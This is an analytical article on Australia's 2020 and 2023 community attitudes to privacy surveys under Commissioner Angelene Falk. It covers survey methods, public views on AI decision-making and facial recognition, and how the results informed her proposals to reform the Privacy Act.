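# AI and facial recognition in Australia's privacy attitude surveys under Angelene Falk, 2020 and 2023

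## The regulator, the law and how the surveys were conducted

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's privacy regulator, commissions the Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey (ACAPS) about every three years. The national survey covers adults' privacy concerns, which organisations they trust with their personal information and what rules they want. Angelene Falk led the OAIC during the 2020 and 2023 editions. Both covered artificial intelligence (AI) and biometric information, which is data about a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as an image of their face. Falk used the answers to argue for amending the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on how government agencies and larger businesses handle personal information.

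### The OAIC and Falk's two offices

The OAIC is an independent federal agency. It opened on 1 November 2010 and took over the work of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2017* (Van Souwe, Gates and colleagues, 2017) lists three functions for it: privacy, freedom of information (the public's right to see government documents) and policy on how the government manages its information.

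Falk had held senior posts at the OAIC since 2012 and had been its acting head since March 2018, according to GovTech Review's *Australian Privacy Commissioner named* (2018). Her first three-year appointment began on 16 August 2018 and made her both Australian Information Commissioner, who heads the agency, and Privacy Commissioner. The government reappointed her for three more years in August 2021, as the OAIC's *Commissioner Falk reappointed* (2021) records. The two offices separated when Carly Kind started as Privacy Commissioner on 26 February 2024, according to the OAIC's *Appointment of next Australian Information Commissioner* (2024), while Falk stayed on as Information Commissioner until 15 August. In *Appointment of the Australian Information Commissioner* (2024), Dreyfus, the attorney-general at the time, named Elizabeth Tydd to succeed her.

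Falk therefore held both offices during the fieldwork for each survey. She also wrote the forewords to the OAIC's two reports, *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2020* and *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023*.

### Whom the Privacy Act covers

The Act covers federal government agencies and organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million. It also covers some smaller businesses. The OAIC's *Rights and responsibilities* lists health services, credit reporting bodies, federal contractors and firms that buy or sell personal information among them. Most other small businesses are exempt, as are registered political parties, media organisations doing journalism (if they have publicly committed to privacy standards) and, in some situations, employers handling their own staff's records.

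The Act also excludes state and territory agencies, which matters for facial recognition because these include state police forces. The 2023 survey combined "state and federal police" in a single item, so its results don't separate state forces from the federal force, which the Act covers.

### Three uses of biometric information, and the consent rule

Facial recognition software takes a digital image of a face, extracts the distinctive features as data called a biometric template, and compares that template with one or more others.

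In one-to-one matching, the software compares a person with their own record to confirm their identity. KWM's *AI Guide Facial Recognition* (2022), a law firm's briefing, gives the example of SmartGates, the automated gates at Australian airports, which compare a traveller's face with the data in their passport chip. In one-to-many matching, the software compares a face with a database of many people to find out whose it is. Police do this when they run a suspect's image against a collection of photographs. A shop does it when its cameras scan every customer to find the few it has banned, whereas an airport gate needs to scan only the traveller using it.

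Biometric analysis uses software, often AI, to infer a trait from biometric information, without necessarily identifying the person. For example, a website might estimate from a selfie whether a user is over 18, or a camera above an advertising screen might be used to estimate a passer-by's mood.

The Privacy Act gives extra protection to sensitive information, which includes biometric information used for automated verification (one-to-one matching) or identification (one-to-many matching). The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a guide for shops and other businesses, sets out the general rule that an organisation may collect sensitive information only if the collection is reasonably necessary for its functions and the person consents. Consent must be adequately informed, voluntary, specific and current, and the person must be able to understand what they are agreeing to. A sign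 at the door is generally not enough to obtain consent. The rule is part of a set of principles that took effect in March 2014, so it applied during both surveys.

An organisation does not need consent if a law requires or authorises the collection, as in South Australia, where venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must use facial recognition to keep barred gamblers out. It may also collect without consent if it reasonably believes it must do so to lessen a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, and asking for consent is unreasonable or impracticable. A similar exception covers action against suspected unlawful activity, and law enforcement bodies have a separate exception. One-to-many matching often depends on these exceptions because, as the OAIC acknowledges, a business can seldom get valid consent from everyone who enters a public space.

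### How the series developed

The Privacy Commissioner, then part of the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, surveyed the public in 1990, 1991, 1993 and 1994, according to the OAIC's *Community attitudes to privacy survey, Research report 2013* (2013). The survey's current form dates from 2001, the year the Privacy Act's extension to private companies took effect. For the Office of the Federal Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy and the Community* (2001), Roy Morgan Research interviewed 1,524 adults by phone, picked at random from the phone directory within quotas, and asked them 47 questions. About one in five of the people it contacted completed the interview.

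The Office of the Federal Privacy Commissioner's *Community attitudes to privacy survey 2004* (2004) repeated most of those questions with 1,507 adults, and a 2007 edition surveyed 1,503. Interviewers still used the telephone in 2013, when they surveyed 1,000 people, but by then the researchers had added mobile numbers because fewer young people had a landline.

In 2017 the firm Wallis surveyed 800 people by telephone and 1,000 online. Van Souwe and colleagues cautioned that people answer somewhat differently online and by telephone, and that answers to open questions are recorded differently. Online respondents type their answers for a researcher to code later, while telephone interviewers match spoken answers to a list on the spot. In 2020 and 2023 every respondent answered online, which complicates comparison with earlier years.

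The OAIC counts the 2020 survey as the fifth since 2001 and the 2023 survey as the sixth, but they are the sixth and seventh if the published 2004 edition is included. The difference doesn't affect the results.

### The 2020 and 2023 designs

Lonergan Research, a Sydney firm, conducted both surveys and wrote the questionnaires with the OAIC. Both organisations first tested the questions on trial respondents to check that people understood them as intended. The wording deserves close reading because the OAIC helped write the questions and later cited the answers in its submissions on the law.

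| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 17 February to 16 March | 18 to 28 March |
| Respondents | 2,688 (2,866 in the summary) | 1,916 |
| Recruitment | 39% by phone, the rest online | All from an online panel |
| Questions | 76 | 86 |
| Length of full questionnaire | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Answers per general module | About 1,500 | 1,626 to 1,653 |
| Answers to parents' module | 789 | 679 |

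In 2020 Lonergan divided the survey's 40 minutes of questions into five modules of eight to ten minutes each, because few people will answer questions for that long. Any adult could answer four of the modules, and the fifth was for parents and carers. Respondents could complete no more than two modules in a day. Lonergan generally sent each person to the module that had the fewest answers from people of their age, gender and location. The percentages on any one topic are therefore based on about 1,500 people, not everyone who took part.

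Lonergan's recruiters called mobile numbers and sent people a link to the online questionnaire, with a $1,000 prize draw as the incentive. They recruited by phone because the OAIC wanted respondents who did not belong to paid market research panels.

For the 2020 survey, the OAIC gives a total of 2,866 "unique respondents" in its summary but 2,688 in its method table. The smaller total is probably right, because the table lists 1,043 people recruited by phone and 1,645 recruited online, which add up to 2,688. It also fits the quoted phone share of 39%, whereas 1,043 is only 36% of 2,866. The survey's percentages come from its modules, so the difference of 178 people doesn't affect them.

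The main 2020 fieldwork took place just before COVID-19 became widespread in Australia. From 7 to 9 April, Lonergan asked a separate sample of 1,004 panel members about privacy in the pandemic, and the OAIC reported their answers in a dedicated chapter.

In 2023 Lonergan stopped recruiting by phone. Each panel member first answered general questions and one module. Parents of children aged 2 to 17 received the module on children's privacy, and Lonergan randomly assigned everyone else one of the other three. It then offered an extra payment to people who came back for the remaining modules, and 82% completed them. In total, 1,653 people answered the questions on biometrics, and 1,642 answered the AI questions, which were in a module about which uses of personal information are fair and reasonable.

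### How the 2023 questionnaire explained biometrics and AI

The OAIC described biometrics to respondents as biological and behavioural information about them, such as fingerprints, facial images, voiceprints, iris scans, DNA, keystroke patterns and the way a person walks. The main questions on comfort used this broad term rather than "facial recognition", so someone who said they were comfortable with biometrics for everyday banking may have been thinking of a fingerprint scan on a phone.

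One question listed nine situations for one-to-one matching, among them passport control, banking and entry to a workplace. Another listed six for one-to-many matching, from police work to advertising in shopping centres. A further question named four purposes of biometric analysis:

- determining a person's health or disease status
- estimating age, sex, gender or ethnicity
- identifying behaviour that may indicate what a person is likely to do
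- identifying feelings or emotional state

The wording was not neutral between the two kinds of matching. Before answering about one-to-many uses, respondents read that an organisation will often collect their biometric information even if they are not the person it is trying to identify, and that it sometimes collects from everyone who enters a space. This is accurate, but the one-to-one question had no comparable statement of the privacy drawbacks. That difference could explain part of any gap in comfort between the two. The one-to-one list also had an odd item on personal devices, which gave both unlocking a phone and fitness data as examples, although recording fitness data does not confirm anyone's identity.

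Before answering three questions about AI, respondents read that many organisations now use "artificial intelligence or automated decision-making processes" to make decisions about them, possibly relying on their personal information. The examples were diagnosing illnesses, generating credit scores and making hiring decisions. One question asked which conditions respondents considered essential before an organisation used AI for a decision that might affect them. The others asked how comfortable they were with government agencies, and then with businesses, using AI and their personal information to make decisions about them.

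The definition combines AI with automated decision-making, so a credit score calculated from a fixed formula would count. All three examples involve high stakes for the person concerned, which may have made respondents warier than an example like film recommendations would have. None of the questions is about chatbots. Someone could happily use a chatbot every day and still object to software screening their job application, so the answers cannot be taken as opinions of AI tools in general.

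### What quotas and weighting can correct

The OAIC calls both samples nationally representative. In a survey that relies on a panel, this means the sample matches the population on the characteristics the researchers chose to control.

Survey companies use quotas and weighting to make their samples match the population. A quota sets how many people of each kind to admit, so once enough men over 65 have taken part, the survey closes to others in that group. Weighting adjusts the answers afterwards. If women under 35 made up 12% of respondents but 15% of adults, each of their answers would count 1.25 times. For the main 2020 survey, the OAIC describes quotas but no weighting. In 2023, Lonergan set quotas for the first round and then weighted each general module separately, because a different number of people had answered each one.

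Neither tool does anything about characteristics left uncontrolled. The 2001 survey is an example. It had quotas for age, sex and location, yet households with incomes under $30,000 made up 15% of the sample and 24% of the population. The Office of the Federal Privacy Commissioner suspected that the subject itself put people off, since a survey about privacy had to ask them what they earned. (More respondents than usual declined to say, which accounts for part of the shortfall.)

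The difficulty is greater with a paid online panel, because panel membership itself may be the characteristic that matters. Panel members have agreed to give information about themselves in return for a reward. A 40-year-old woman in Brisbane who has done so may be more relaxed about privacy than her neighbour who never would, or she may spend more time online and be more alert to the risks. Counting her answer as 1.25 answers does not add the neighbour's view. People who do not use the internet are missing from the panel. The size and direction of the resulting error are unknown.

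The usual margin of error does not account for any of this. For a random sample of 1,650 people, it would be about 2.4 percentage points either way on a result near 50%. That figure covers only random variation in who is selected and assumes that everyone had a known chance of selection, so for the 2023 survey it is better treated as a minimum.

Weighting also cannot undo the questionnaire's effect on the people answering it. The OAIC noted that respondents in 2023 read a description of the OAIC and its role early in the survey, and that this probably raised the number who later said they would take a data breach to it.

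For the 2026 edition, the OAIC (2026) switched to a probability-based panel, which recruits by random selection, and changed the weighting to cover education and language spoken at home as well as age and location.

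## The 2020 survey and Falk's use of it up to 2022

The OAIC reported that 84% of respondents in 2020 agreed that people should have a right to know if AI is used to make a decision affecting them. It also found that 82% agreed that people should have a right to human review of any such decision, even if this costs the organisation money. Only 24% thought that decisions made or assisted by AI would generally be fairer than human ones, while 32% disagreed and 45% took neither side.

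| Share who agreed | All | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to know if AI made a decision | 84% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| Right to human review | 82% | 74% | 80% | 89% |
| A human should be responsible for AI decisions | 79% | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| Organisations should explain what information AI considers and its weight | 78% | 69% | 76% | 85% |
| Happy with AI if it makes a product or service cheaper | 34% | 43% | 37% | 27% |
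| AI decisions are generally fairer | 24% | 31% | 25% | 17% |

Older people were more supportive of safeguards and expected less of the technology. Even in the youngest group, about 70% or more supported each safeguard.

People tend to agree with statements that a survey puts to them, which may have raised the figures for safeguards. This tendency can't explain most of the result, because the same people, answering in the same format, mostly did not agree that AI was fairer. A bigger weakness is that the safeguards appeared to cost respondents nothing. In the statement about human review, the organisation bore the expense, though a company might pass it on in higher prices.

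In the survey, 24% of respondents were comfortable with public bodies using AI and personal information to make decisions about them, and 49% were uncomfortable. Fewer were comfortable with private organisations doing this (13%), and more were uncomfortable (64%).

Respondents were more likely to put identity theft and fraud (76%) than AI (24%) among the biggest privacy risks. Most (77%) called it misuse to apply AI to their information without their knowledge, but the example given was hiding advertisements or articles from people because of their race or gender, so some may have been objecting to the discrimination.

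### Biometric information and facial recognition

Two-thirds of respondents (66%) were reluctant to provide biometric information to any business, organisation or government agency. Financial information was the only type that more respondents (73%) were reluctant to provide. 35% were comfortable with the collection of their facial image and 41% were uncomfortable. Respondents were more comfortable with fingerprints (43% comfortable) and least comfortable with DNA (55% uncomfortable).

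Those questions named no purpose. When Lonergan asked about particular uses of biometric information, the answers varied widely:

| Use | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity for a government service | 53% | 25% |
| Everyday banking | 49% | 29% |
| Get on a flight | 49% | 24% |
| Enter a place of work or study | 43% | 27% |
| Verify age online | 37% | 36% |
| Verify identity for a business's service | 33% | 40% |
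| Enter a pub, club, bar or hotel | 31% | 43% |
| Shop in a retail store | 25% | 52% |

The items on government and business services are the most useful to compare because both concerned verifying identity. Comfort was 20 points lower for business services. In a more general question, 48% considered government trustworthy to collect and use biometric information, but only 23% said this of businesses. Almost half of respondents were nevertheless comfortable using biometrics for banking, although banks are businesses too. The OAIC pointed out that people trusted financial institutions with personal information about as much as they trusted the federal government (50% and 51%), whereas 42% considered retail stores untrustworthy.

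Police use had the most support. Among respondents, 58% were comfortable with law enforcement using facial recognition and video surveillance to identify suspects, and 23% were uncomfortable. The item combined two technologies, so someone thinking of ordinary security footage could have answered "comfortable". It also left open whether police would search photographs of convicted offenders or of everyone with a driver's licence.

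Wording had a large effect in this part of the survey, so small differences deserve little weight. Only 37% of respondents were comfortable with a government body using "biometrics and smart technologies" to deliver services, with verifying identity by phone as the example. That is 16 percentage points lower than for a very similar use in the table.

### Companies' use of personal data

Most respondents were uncomfortable with online businesses tracking their location through a phone or browser (62%), keeping databases of what they had said and done online (62%), and targeting advertising at them on that basis (58%). Among people aged 65 and over, 47% were very uncomfortable with location tracking, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 24, though the younger group had only 108 respondents.

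Most respondents (58%) agreed it was "fair enough" to share some personal information in order to use a service, and 48% preferred relevant advertisements if they had to see any. But most objected when an organisation went further than the exchange required. If it used information for a purpose other than the one it was supplied for, 84% considered this misuse, the same share as for uses that caused them harm. For 81%, misuse included asking for information that seemed irrelevant to a transaction, and for 79% it included inferring such things as their sexual orientation, mental health or political views from their online activity.

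Across these subjects, the purpose and the organisation generally mattered more to respondents than the technology. Most approved of police using facial recognition, while most opposed shops using biometrics. The kind of use also mattered within government. 40% were comfortable with agencies using their information for research and to develop services or policy, compared with 24% who were comfortable with public bodies using AI to make decisions.

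### Why Falk thought consent was not enough

Falk released the results on 24 September 2020, as the government was preparing to review the Privacy Act. She said in the OAIC's announcement (2020) that her office would use them in its contribution to the review. The Attorney-General's Department, which ran the review, published an issues paper that year. Falk responded on 11 December with the OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2020), a submission with 70 recommendations.

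The Act relied on organisations to tell people how they would use personal information, and to obtain consent for sensitive information and some further uses. Falk argued that this no longer protected people online. In the survey, 69% said they did not read website privacy policies, mainly because of their length. This figure must include occasional readers, since only 10% never read them. Just 37% were confident they understood the policies they did read. A shorter policy is easier to follow but leaves out details a person may need, and people do not have time to study the policy of every organisation that handles their data.

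Even someone who understands a policy may have no real choice. Falk cited another 2020 survey, by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, in which 69% of consumers who read privacy policies had accepted terms that made them uncomfortable. They did so mainly because they could not otherwise get the product. People also cannot foresee what a company will infer about them later by combining data from several sources, and they tend to give too much weight to the immediate benefit of a service.

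For these reasons, Falk opposed requiring consent more often. She expected people would tick boxes without thinking, even where the risk was high and the choice mattered. She wanted to keep consent for high-risk uses, make its conditions stricter, and give organisations a separate duty to behave fairly.

### The fair and reasonable test

The existing law required organisations to collect personal information by fair and lawful means, but this rule did not cover what happened to the information afterwards. In the part of its submission on fairness, the OAIC (2020) gave the example of a flashlight app that secretly collected people's locations and shared them with advertisers. The collection might have broken the law, but the sharing did not clearly do so, because the app had collected the data for that purpose.

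Falk proposed that whenever an organisation collected, used or disclosed people's data, its conduct would have to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances, even if an individual consents". Her proposal built on a recommendation from the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, and she drew on privacy law in Canada, Europe and New Zealand. The department included the test in its discussion paper of October 2021. Falk supported it in the OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2021), her second submission, dated 23 December, and suggested that the law list eight factors:

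- whether the person would reasonably expect the collection, use or disclosure
- the kinds, sensitivity and amount of information
- the foreseeable risk of unjustified harm to the person
- whether the organisation reasonably needs to do it for its functions
- whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits
- the best interests of the child, if the information is about one
- whether it is lawful
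- the effect on the public interest in privacy

The department had also listed transparency. Falk removed it because openness about an unfair practice does not make the practice fair. An organisation would weigh the factors together and not have to satisfy each one separately. The existing rules on necessity and consent would apply alongside the test.

If a shop wanted to scan its customers' faces to choose which advertisements to show them, and had their valid consent, it would still have to show under the existing rules that the scanning was reasonably necessary for its functions. Falk noted that this is a weak limit on businesses built around data, because a company defines its own functions. Under the new test, the shop would have to consider the possible harm to customers and whether less intrusive means could bring a similar benefit at similar cost. The customers' consent would count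 in its favour, but the shop could not, in her phrase, "consent out" of the test.

The survey supports the aim of this proposal better than it supports the proposal itself. Large majorities objected to harmful uses and to uses beyond the original purpose, but none of the figures Falk cited shows whether people would still object to a practice they had properly consented to. And 87% of respondents wanted more choice and control over their information, which could equally support stronger consent. Falk's answer was that a choice is only meaningful if the options are fair.

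### The rulings on 7-Eleven and Clearview AI

Between her two submissions, Falk applied the existing law to two companies that used facial recognition. The first was the convenience chain 7-Eleven, which had put tablets with cameras in 700 stores to survey customers about their experience. The OAIC reported that customers completed 1.6 million surveys in the first ten months. Software turned their facial images into templates, or "faceprints", and compared them to detect responses that might not be genuine. The OAIC's *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (2021), dated 29 September, addressed whether customers had consented and whether the collection was reasonably necessary. Falk ruled that 7-Eleven had breached the Act and that the benefit to the business was not proportionate to the effect on privacy.

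In October 2021 Falk ruled against Clearview AI, an American company, after a joint investigation with Britain's privacy regulator. Clearview had copied images of faces from the internet to build a database that police could search to identify people. She found the practice "unreasonably intrusive and unfair". She ordered the company to stop collecting facial images from people in Australia and to destroy those it held.

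The passages that Falk later repeated in her December 2021 submission, and those that her critics quoted, concern proportionality, harm and what people would expect, and do not mention the survey. The survey would not have settled the Clearview case. Most respondents accepted police use of facial recognition, but most also rejected the use of their information for a second purpose, and Clearview's service involved both.

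The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objected to both decisions. Its *Crikey! Those Aussies Are Having a Winge About Facial Recognition…* (2021) argued that faces are not secret, since anyone with a photograph can make a faceprint, so collecting them creates no inherent risk. Falk was concerned that people cannot replace their face as they would a stolen password. Her December submission added that identification systems can collect biometric information from large numbers of people without their knowledge. That risk exists whether or not faces are secret. ITIF also noted that 7-Eleven deleted the images after seven days, but the company kept the faceprints indefinitely, according to *Insights from OAIC investigations into Uber, 7-Eleven, Clearview AI*, a summary by the law firm Lander & Rogers.

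A second objection, from ITIF, was that Falk's standard was arbitrary because it relied on her own view that the risks outweighed the benefits. Her method was to ask whether 7-Eleven could have achieved its aim less intrusively. It could have asked customers if they had already answered the survey in that store in the past 20 hours. Some might have lied, but a few duplicate responses to a feedback survey would have done little harm. ITIF is right, though, that the final weighing was a matter of judgement.

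ITIF argued that Clearview caused almost no further loss of privacy by copying images already on the public internet. Falk reasoned that people who post a photograph do not expect a company to make a biometric template from it for an unrelated purpose. It is harder to answer ITIF's practical objection that Clearview could not reliably tell which faces in its database belonged to people in Australia.

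### From survey figures to restrictions and bans

In her 2020 submission, Falk named five practices that the law might ban fully or partly. By December 2021 she was recommending two levels of control. An organisation using a restricted practice would have to identify the privacy risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them and undergo regular independent audits. A prohibited practice would be illegal except where the public interest justified it. The table gives the main practices and the survey figures she cited for them in one or both submissions.

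| Practice | 2020 proposal | 2021 proposal | Survey figure cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling children or targeting advertising at them | Full or partial ban | Ban | 84% of parents said children should grow up without it |
| Inappropriate monitoring through a person's own device | Full or partial ban | Ban | 83% called it misuse if a device secretly listened and shared conversations |
| Scraping (bulk copying) of personal information from online platforms | Full or partial ban | Ban | 70% considered social media companies untrustworthy |
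| Handling location data | Full or partial ban | Restriction, if on a large scale | 72% of older people were uncomfortable with online businesses tracking them |
| Using AI for significant decisions about people | Full or partial ban for certain uses | Restriction | 84% wanted a right to know, 78% an explanation |
| Commercial one-to-many biometric matching | Not on the list | Ban | 66% were reluctant to provide biometric information, 52% uncomfortable with its use in shops |

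The figures on children and listening devices match the proposals closely. The scraping figure does not, because it measures distrust of social media companies rather than views on whether outsiders should be able to copy what people post there. On location, Falk cited the 72% figure for older people in both submissions, although the figure for all adults was 62%, which would still have supported her case.

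On automated decisions, both the survey evidence and Falk's recommendations were strongest on openness. She wanted organisations to explain which types of personal information they used in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and how much weight each type had. European law has a comparable protection for decisions made "solely" by automated means, but Falk considered that too narrow because a company could avoid it by adding a token human step. When discussing AI in her two submissions, she did not cite the 82% who wanted a right to human review. Her four recommendations on automated decisions in 2021 did not include such a right either, though a year earlier she had suggested the European rule, which provides for human intervention, as a possible starting point.

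The proposed ban on commercial one-to-many matching appeared only after the two rulings. The survey results had not changed in the meantime, so Falk's enforcement work probably prompted the proposal. She argued that private companies could rarely justify the technology for commercial purposes, while police and other government bodies might have public interest reasons to use it. Survey respondents had made a similar distinction between police and shops.

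The 2020 survey, unlike the 2023 one, did not distinguish one-to-many from one-to-one matching. Someone asked about using biometrics to "shop in a retail store" might have imagined paying with their face or having a camera scan them at the door. The finding that 52% were uncomfortable therefore supports limits on biometrics in shops more clearly than it supports a ban on one-to-many matching in particular. Falk's submission also repeated the survey report's mistaken claim that a majority were uncomfortable with biometrics in shops, in pubs and for access to business services, when only the figure for shops was above half.

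## The 2023 survey and what had changed since 2020

Unlike the 2020 survey, the 2023 survey told respondents why a shop might want their biometric information. The OAIC reported that 40% were comfortable with a store using one-to-many matching to exclude customers for past behaviour, and 37% were uncomfortable. Only 19% were comfortable with a store recognising customers so that staff could recommend products, and 60% were uncomfortable. Both items describe a shop checking people against a database, so the gap mostly reflects the difference in purpose.

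### Facial recognition and other biometrics

| One-to-many use | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| State and federal police, for public safety | 60% | 21% |
| Licensed venue excluding patrons for past behaviour | 46% | 31% |
| Gambling venue identifying people who have excluded themselves | 45% | 31% |
| Store excluding customers for past behaviour | 40% | 37% |
| Store recognising customers to recommend products | 19% | 60% |
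| Shopping centre targeting advertisements | 17% | 63% |

Police use had the most support, especially among people aged 55 and over (66%). But "public safety" is a favourable description that could cover both searching for a missing child and scanning everyone at a protest.

"Past behaviour" is just as broad, since it could mean shoplifting or assault. A 2026 retail industry survey suggests that the type of behaviour matters. According to Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition*, 72% of more than 2,000 voters supported using the technology to identify people who had been subject to intervention orders, which courts make to protect someone from another person. The council wants shops to be able to use facial recognition, so its figure warrants some caution, but a court order is also a much stronger reason to identify someone than unspecified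 past behaviour.

The share of respondents comfortable with one-to-one matching ranged from 67% at passport control to 33% for entering an entertainment venue. It was 56% for both everyday banking and government services, but 36% for a service provided by a business.

The OAIC concluded that people are generally more comfortable with one-to-one uses. Average comfort was 49% across the nine one-to-one items and about 38% across the six one-to-many items. These averages depend on which uses the OAIC chose to list, and the results for venues were the reverse. More people were comfortable with a licensed venue checking patrons against a database to keep some out (46%) than with confirming their own identity to enter an entertainment venue (33%), even though a privacy warning preceded only the one-to-many items. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether there was a good reason for the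 check than about how the matching worked.

Just over half of people (51%) were uncomfortable with the use of biometric analysis to identify how someone is feeling, and 44% with its use to predict behaviour. Opinion was almost evenly split on estimating age, sex, gender or ethnicity (36% comfortable, 38% uncomfortable). People were most comfortable with its use to determine a person's health or disease status (45% overall and 56% among those aged 18 to 34).

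Respondents again trusted the public sector more than businesses to collect and use biometric information. The share who considered them trustworthy was 69% for border security, 65% for police, 57% for government agencies and 24% for businesses.

The public appeared far more reluctant when Lonergan listed types of personal information and asked which ones it was fair and reasonable to provide when using services in nine sectors. On average, only 8% chose biometric information. The figure for financial institutions was 15%, although 56% in the same survey were comfortable using biometrics for their everyday banking. The banking question gave a specific purpose, confirming the customer's identity, whereas the list gave none. People may also have left biometrics unticked because they did not think a bank needed them.

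Despite this discomfort, only 27% of respondents named facial recognition among the biggest privacy risks they faced, compared with 43% for AI using their personal information and 74% for data breaches. When respondents had to pick a single biggest risk, 2% chose facial recognition and 4% chose AI. The OAIC's announcement of the results on 8 August, *Data breaches seen as number one privacy concern, survey shows* (2023), accordingly led with breaches. In the survey, 47% of respondents said an organisation had told them in the past year that a breach had involved their data.

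### Decisions made with AI

Only 20% of respondents were comfortable with government agencies using AI and their personal information to make decisions about them, and 15% were comfortable with businesses doing so. Comfort with biometric marketing in shops was about as low. 54% were uncomfortable with government agencies using AI this way, and 61% with businesses. Discomfort with business use rose from 49% among people aged 18 to 34 to 72% among those aged 55 and over. Women were more often uncomfortable than men, by 12 percentage points for government and 9 for businesses.

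In a separate question, 70% said it was not fair and reasonable to use personal information for AI-informed decisions that significantly affect someone, while 19% said it was. Opposition appears stronger here than in the comfort questions, probably in part because the answer formats differed. More than a fifth of respondents chose "neither comfortable nor uncomfortable" on the comfort questions, while this question offered only "yes", "no" and "don't know".

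The OAIC's headline finding on AI was that 96% of Australians want some conditions in place before an organisation uses it for a decision that might affect them. Respondents could tick as many of eight conditions as they considered essential, or they could tick "No conditions are necessary". Four per cent ticked that last box, and the 96% is everyone else. Individual conditions drew less support:

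| Condition considered essential | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A right to have a human review the decision | 73% |
| Being told that AI is being used | 71% |
| The organisation must comply with strict privacy rules | 69% |
| A right to request information about how AI decisions are made | 68% |
| Being able to challenge the decision | 64% |
| A clear explanation of how the AI makes decisions | 59% |
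| Testing for bias and discrimination | 57% |
| Checking of the AI's accuracy by a third party | 56% |

The eight percentages add up to 517, so the average respondent ticked about five conditions, but the 96% includes everyone who ticked at least one. In its summary, the OAIC gave human review as an example of what the 96% wanted, so a hurried reader could think that 96% had asked for it.

The list also had no option for people who think organisations should never use AI for such decisions, so they could register their view only by ticking conditions. The 96% therefore combines these opponents with people who would accept AI decisions with safeguards, and the question doesn't show how large each group is. The figure is still good evidence that very few people want AI decisions without any safeguards.

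### What companies do with personal data

Lonergan asked respondents whether eight practices were "fair and reasonable", the words used in the legal test Falk had proposed. Most respondents rejected each one. The largest majorities objected to tracking, profiling and targeting advertisements at children (89%) or other vulnerable people (88%). Almost as many objected to selling or trading personal information (87%), to tracking people's location when the service did not need it (87%) and to advertising based on sensitive information (84%).

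Most respondents (81%) thought it was not fair and reasonable to scrape personal information from online platforms. This is much better evidence than the figure on distrust of social media companies that Falk had cited when she proposed a ban on scraping. But the question used the word "scraping" without explaining it, so some respondents may have reacted to how unpleasant it sounded.

These answers still do not establish whether a practice would meet the legal test, which depends on the circumstances. Respondents saw only a short description that usually omitted the benefits and whether the person would expect the practice. None of the items specified whether the person had consented, so the survey again does not show what people think of a practice they have properly agreed to.

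Half of respondents felt they had no choice but to accept what a service did with their data if they wanted to use it, while 25% disagreed. Most (58%) did not understand what organisations did with the information they collected. Still, 55% thought it fair enough to share some personal information to use a service.

Most respondents (69%) said it was not fair and reasonable to track and profile adults online and target advertisements at them, even without sensitive information. Yet 53% agreed that if they must receive advertisements, they would prefer them to be targeted and relevant. These views are compatible because the second question assumed they would receive advertisements anyway.

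### Whether opinion changed between the surveys

In 2023, 89% of respondents thought people should have a legal right to know when their personal information is used in automated decision-making that could affect them, up from 77% in 2020. But on another question about being told of automated decisions, support seemed to fall from 84% to 71%.

The apparent fall comes from setting two different tasks side by side. In 2020, respondents said how far they agreed that people are entitled to be told when AI is used in a decision about them. In 2023, they picked out essential conditions from the list of eight. Agreeing with a reasonable statement takes little effort, whereas ticking a box requires the respondent to notice the item and to consider it essential. Some people also stop after choosing a few. Two other safeguards fell in the same way:

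| Safeguard | Agreed, 2020 | Ticked as essential, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Being told that AI is used | 84% | 71% |
| Human review | 82% | 73% |
| Explanation of how AI makes decisions | 78% | 59% |

The rise from 77% to 89% is more believable because both surveys offered the same answers: people should have the right, should not have it, or don't know. But the wording of the question changed from what rights "Australians" should have in 2020 to what rights "you" should have in 2023. "Don't know" answers also fell from 13% to 6%. Among people who gave an opinion, support rose from about 89% to 95%, roughly half the 12-point increase among all respondents.

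Support rose for all five rights on the list, by between 9 and 15 percentage points, so the rise was not specific to automated decisions. People may have wanted more privacy rights of every kind after several large data breaches, or the 2023 respondents may have been more willing to give an opinion.

Comfort with government use of AI is a useful test of the smaller changes. It went from 24% of 1,506 respondents in 2020 to 20% of 1,642 in 2023. Even if opinion had stayed exactly the same, two random samples would rarely give identical results. The standard error measures the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. For two percentages it is:

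√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 1,506 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,642) ≈ 0.0148

The standard error of the change is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 4-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors. Researchers usually treat a change of more than about 2 standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a change of at least 2.7 standard errors, in either direction, in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons. For businesses, the rise from 13% to 15% is only about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in ten.

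The result for government is less certain than a fall of 2.7 standard errors would normally be. The OAIC rounded its percentages, so the unrounded fall could have been as small as 3 points, or about 2 standard errors. Weighting usually adds more error. More importantly, the formula assumes simple random samples and the same question each time, and neither survey had a random sample.

The wording of Lonergan's questions also changed, from "public sector organisations" and "private sector organisations" in 2020 to "government agencies" and "businesses" in 2023. The public sector includes hospitals and universities, so someone who pictured a hospital using AI to read a scan in 2020 might have pictured the tax office in 2023.

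Recruitment also changed. About 37% of the people who answered the AI questions in 2020 had been recruited by phone, but everyone in 2023 came from an online panel. Lonergan had dealt with a similar problem when measuring trends between 2017 and 2020, by leaving out the people interviewed by telephone in 2017 and comparing only online answers. In 2020 the OAIC expected that no further adjustment of this kind would be needed if the survey stayed online. The 2023 survey did stay online, but its respondents were recruited differently, and the OAIC's account of its method describes no adjustment for that. Comparing the 2023 results with those of only the online recruits from 2020 would have been a simple check.

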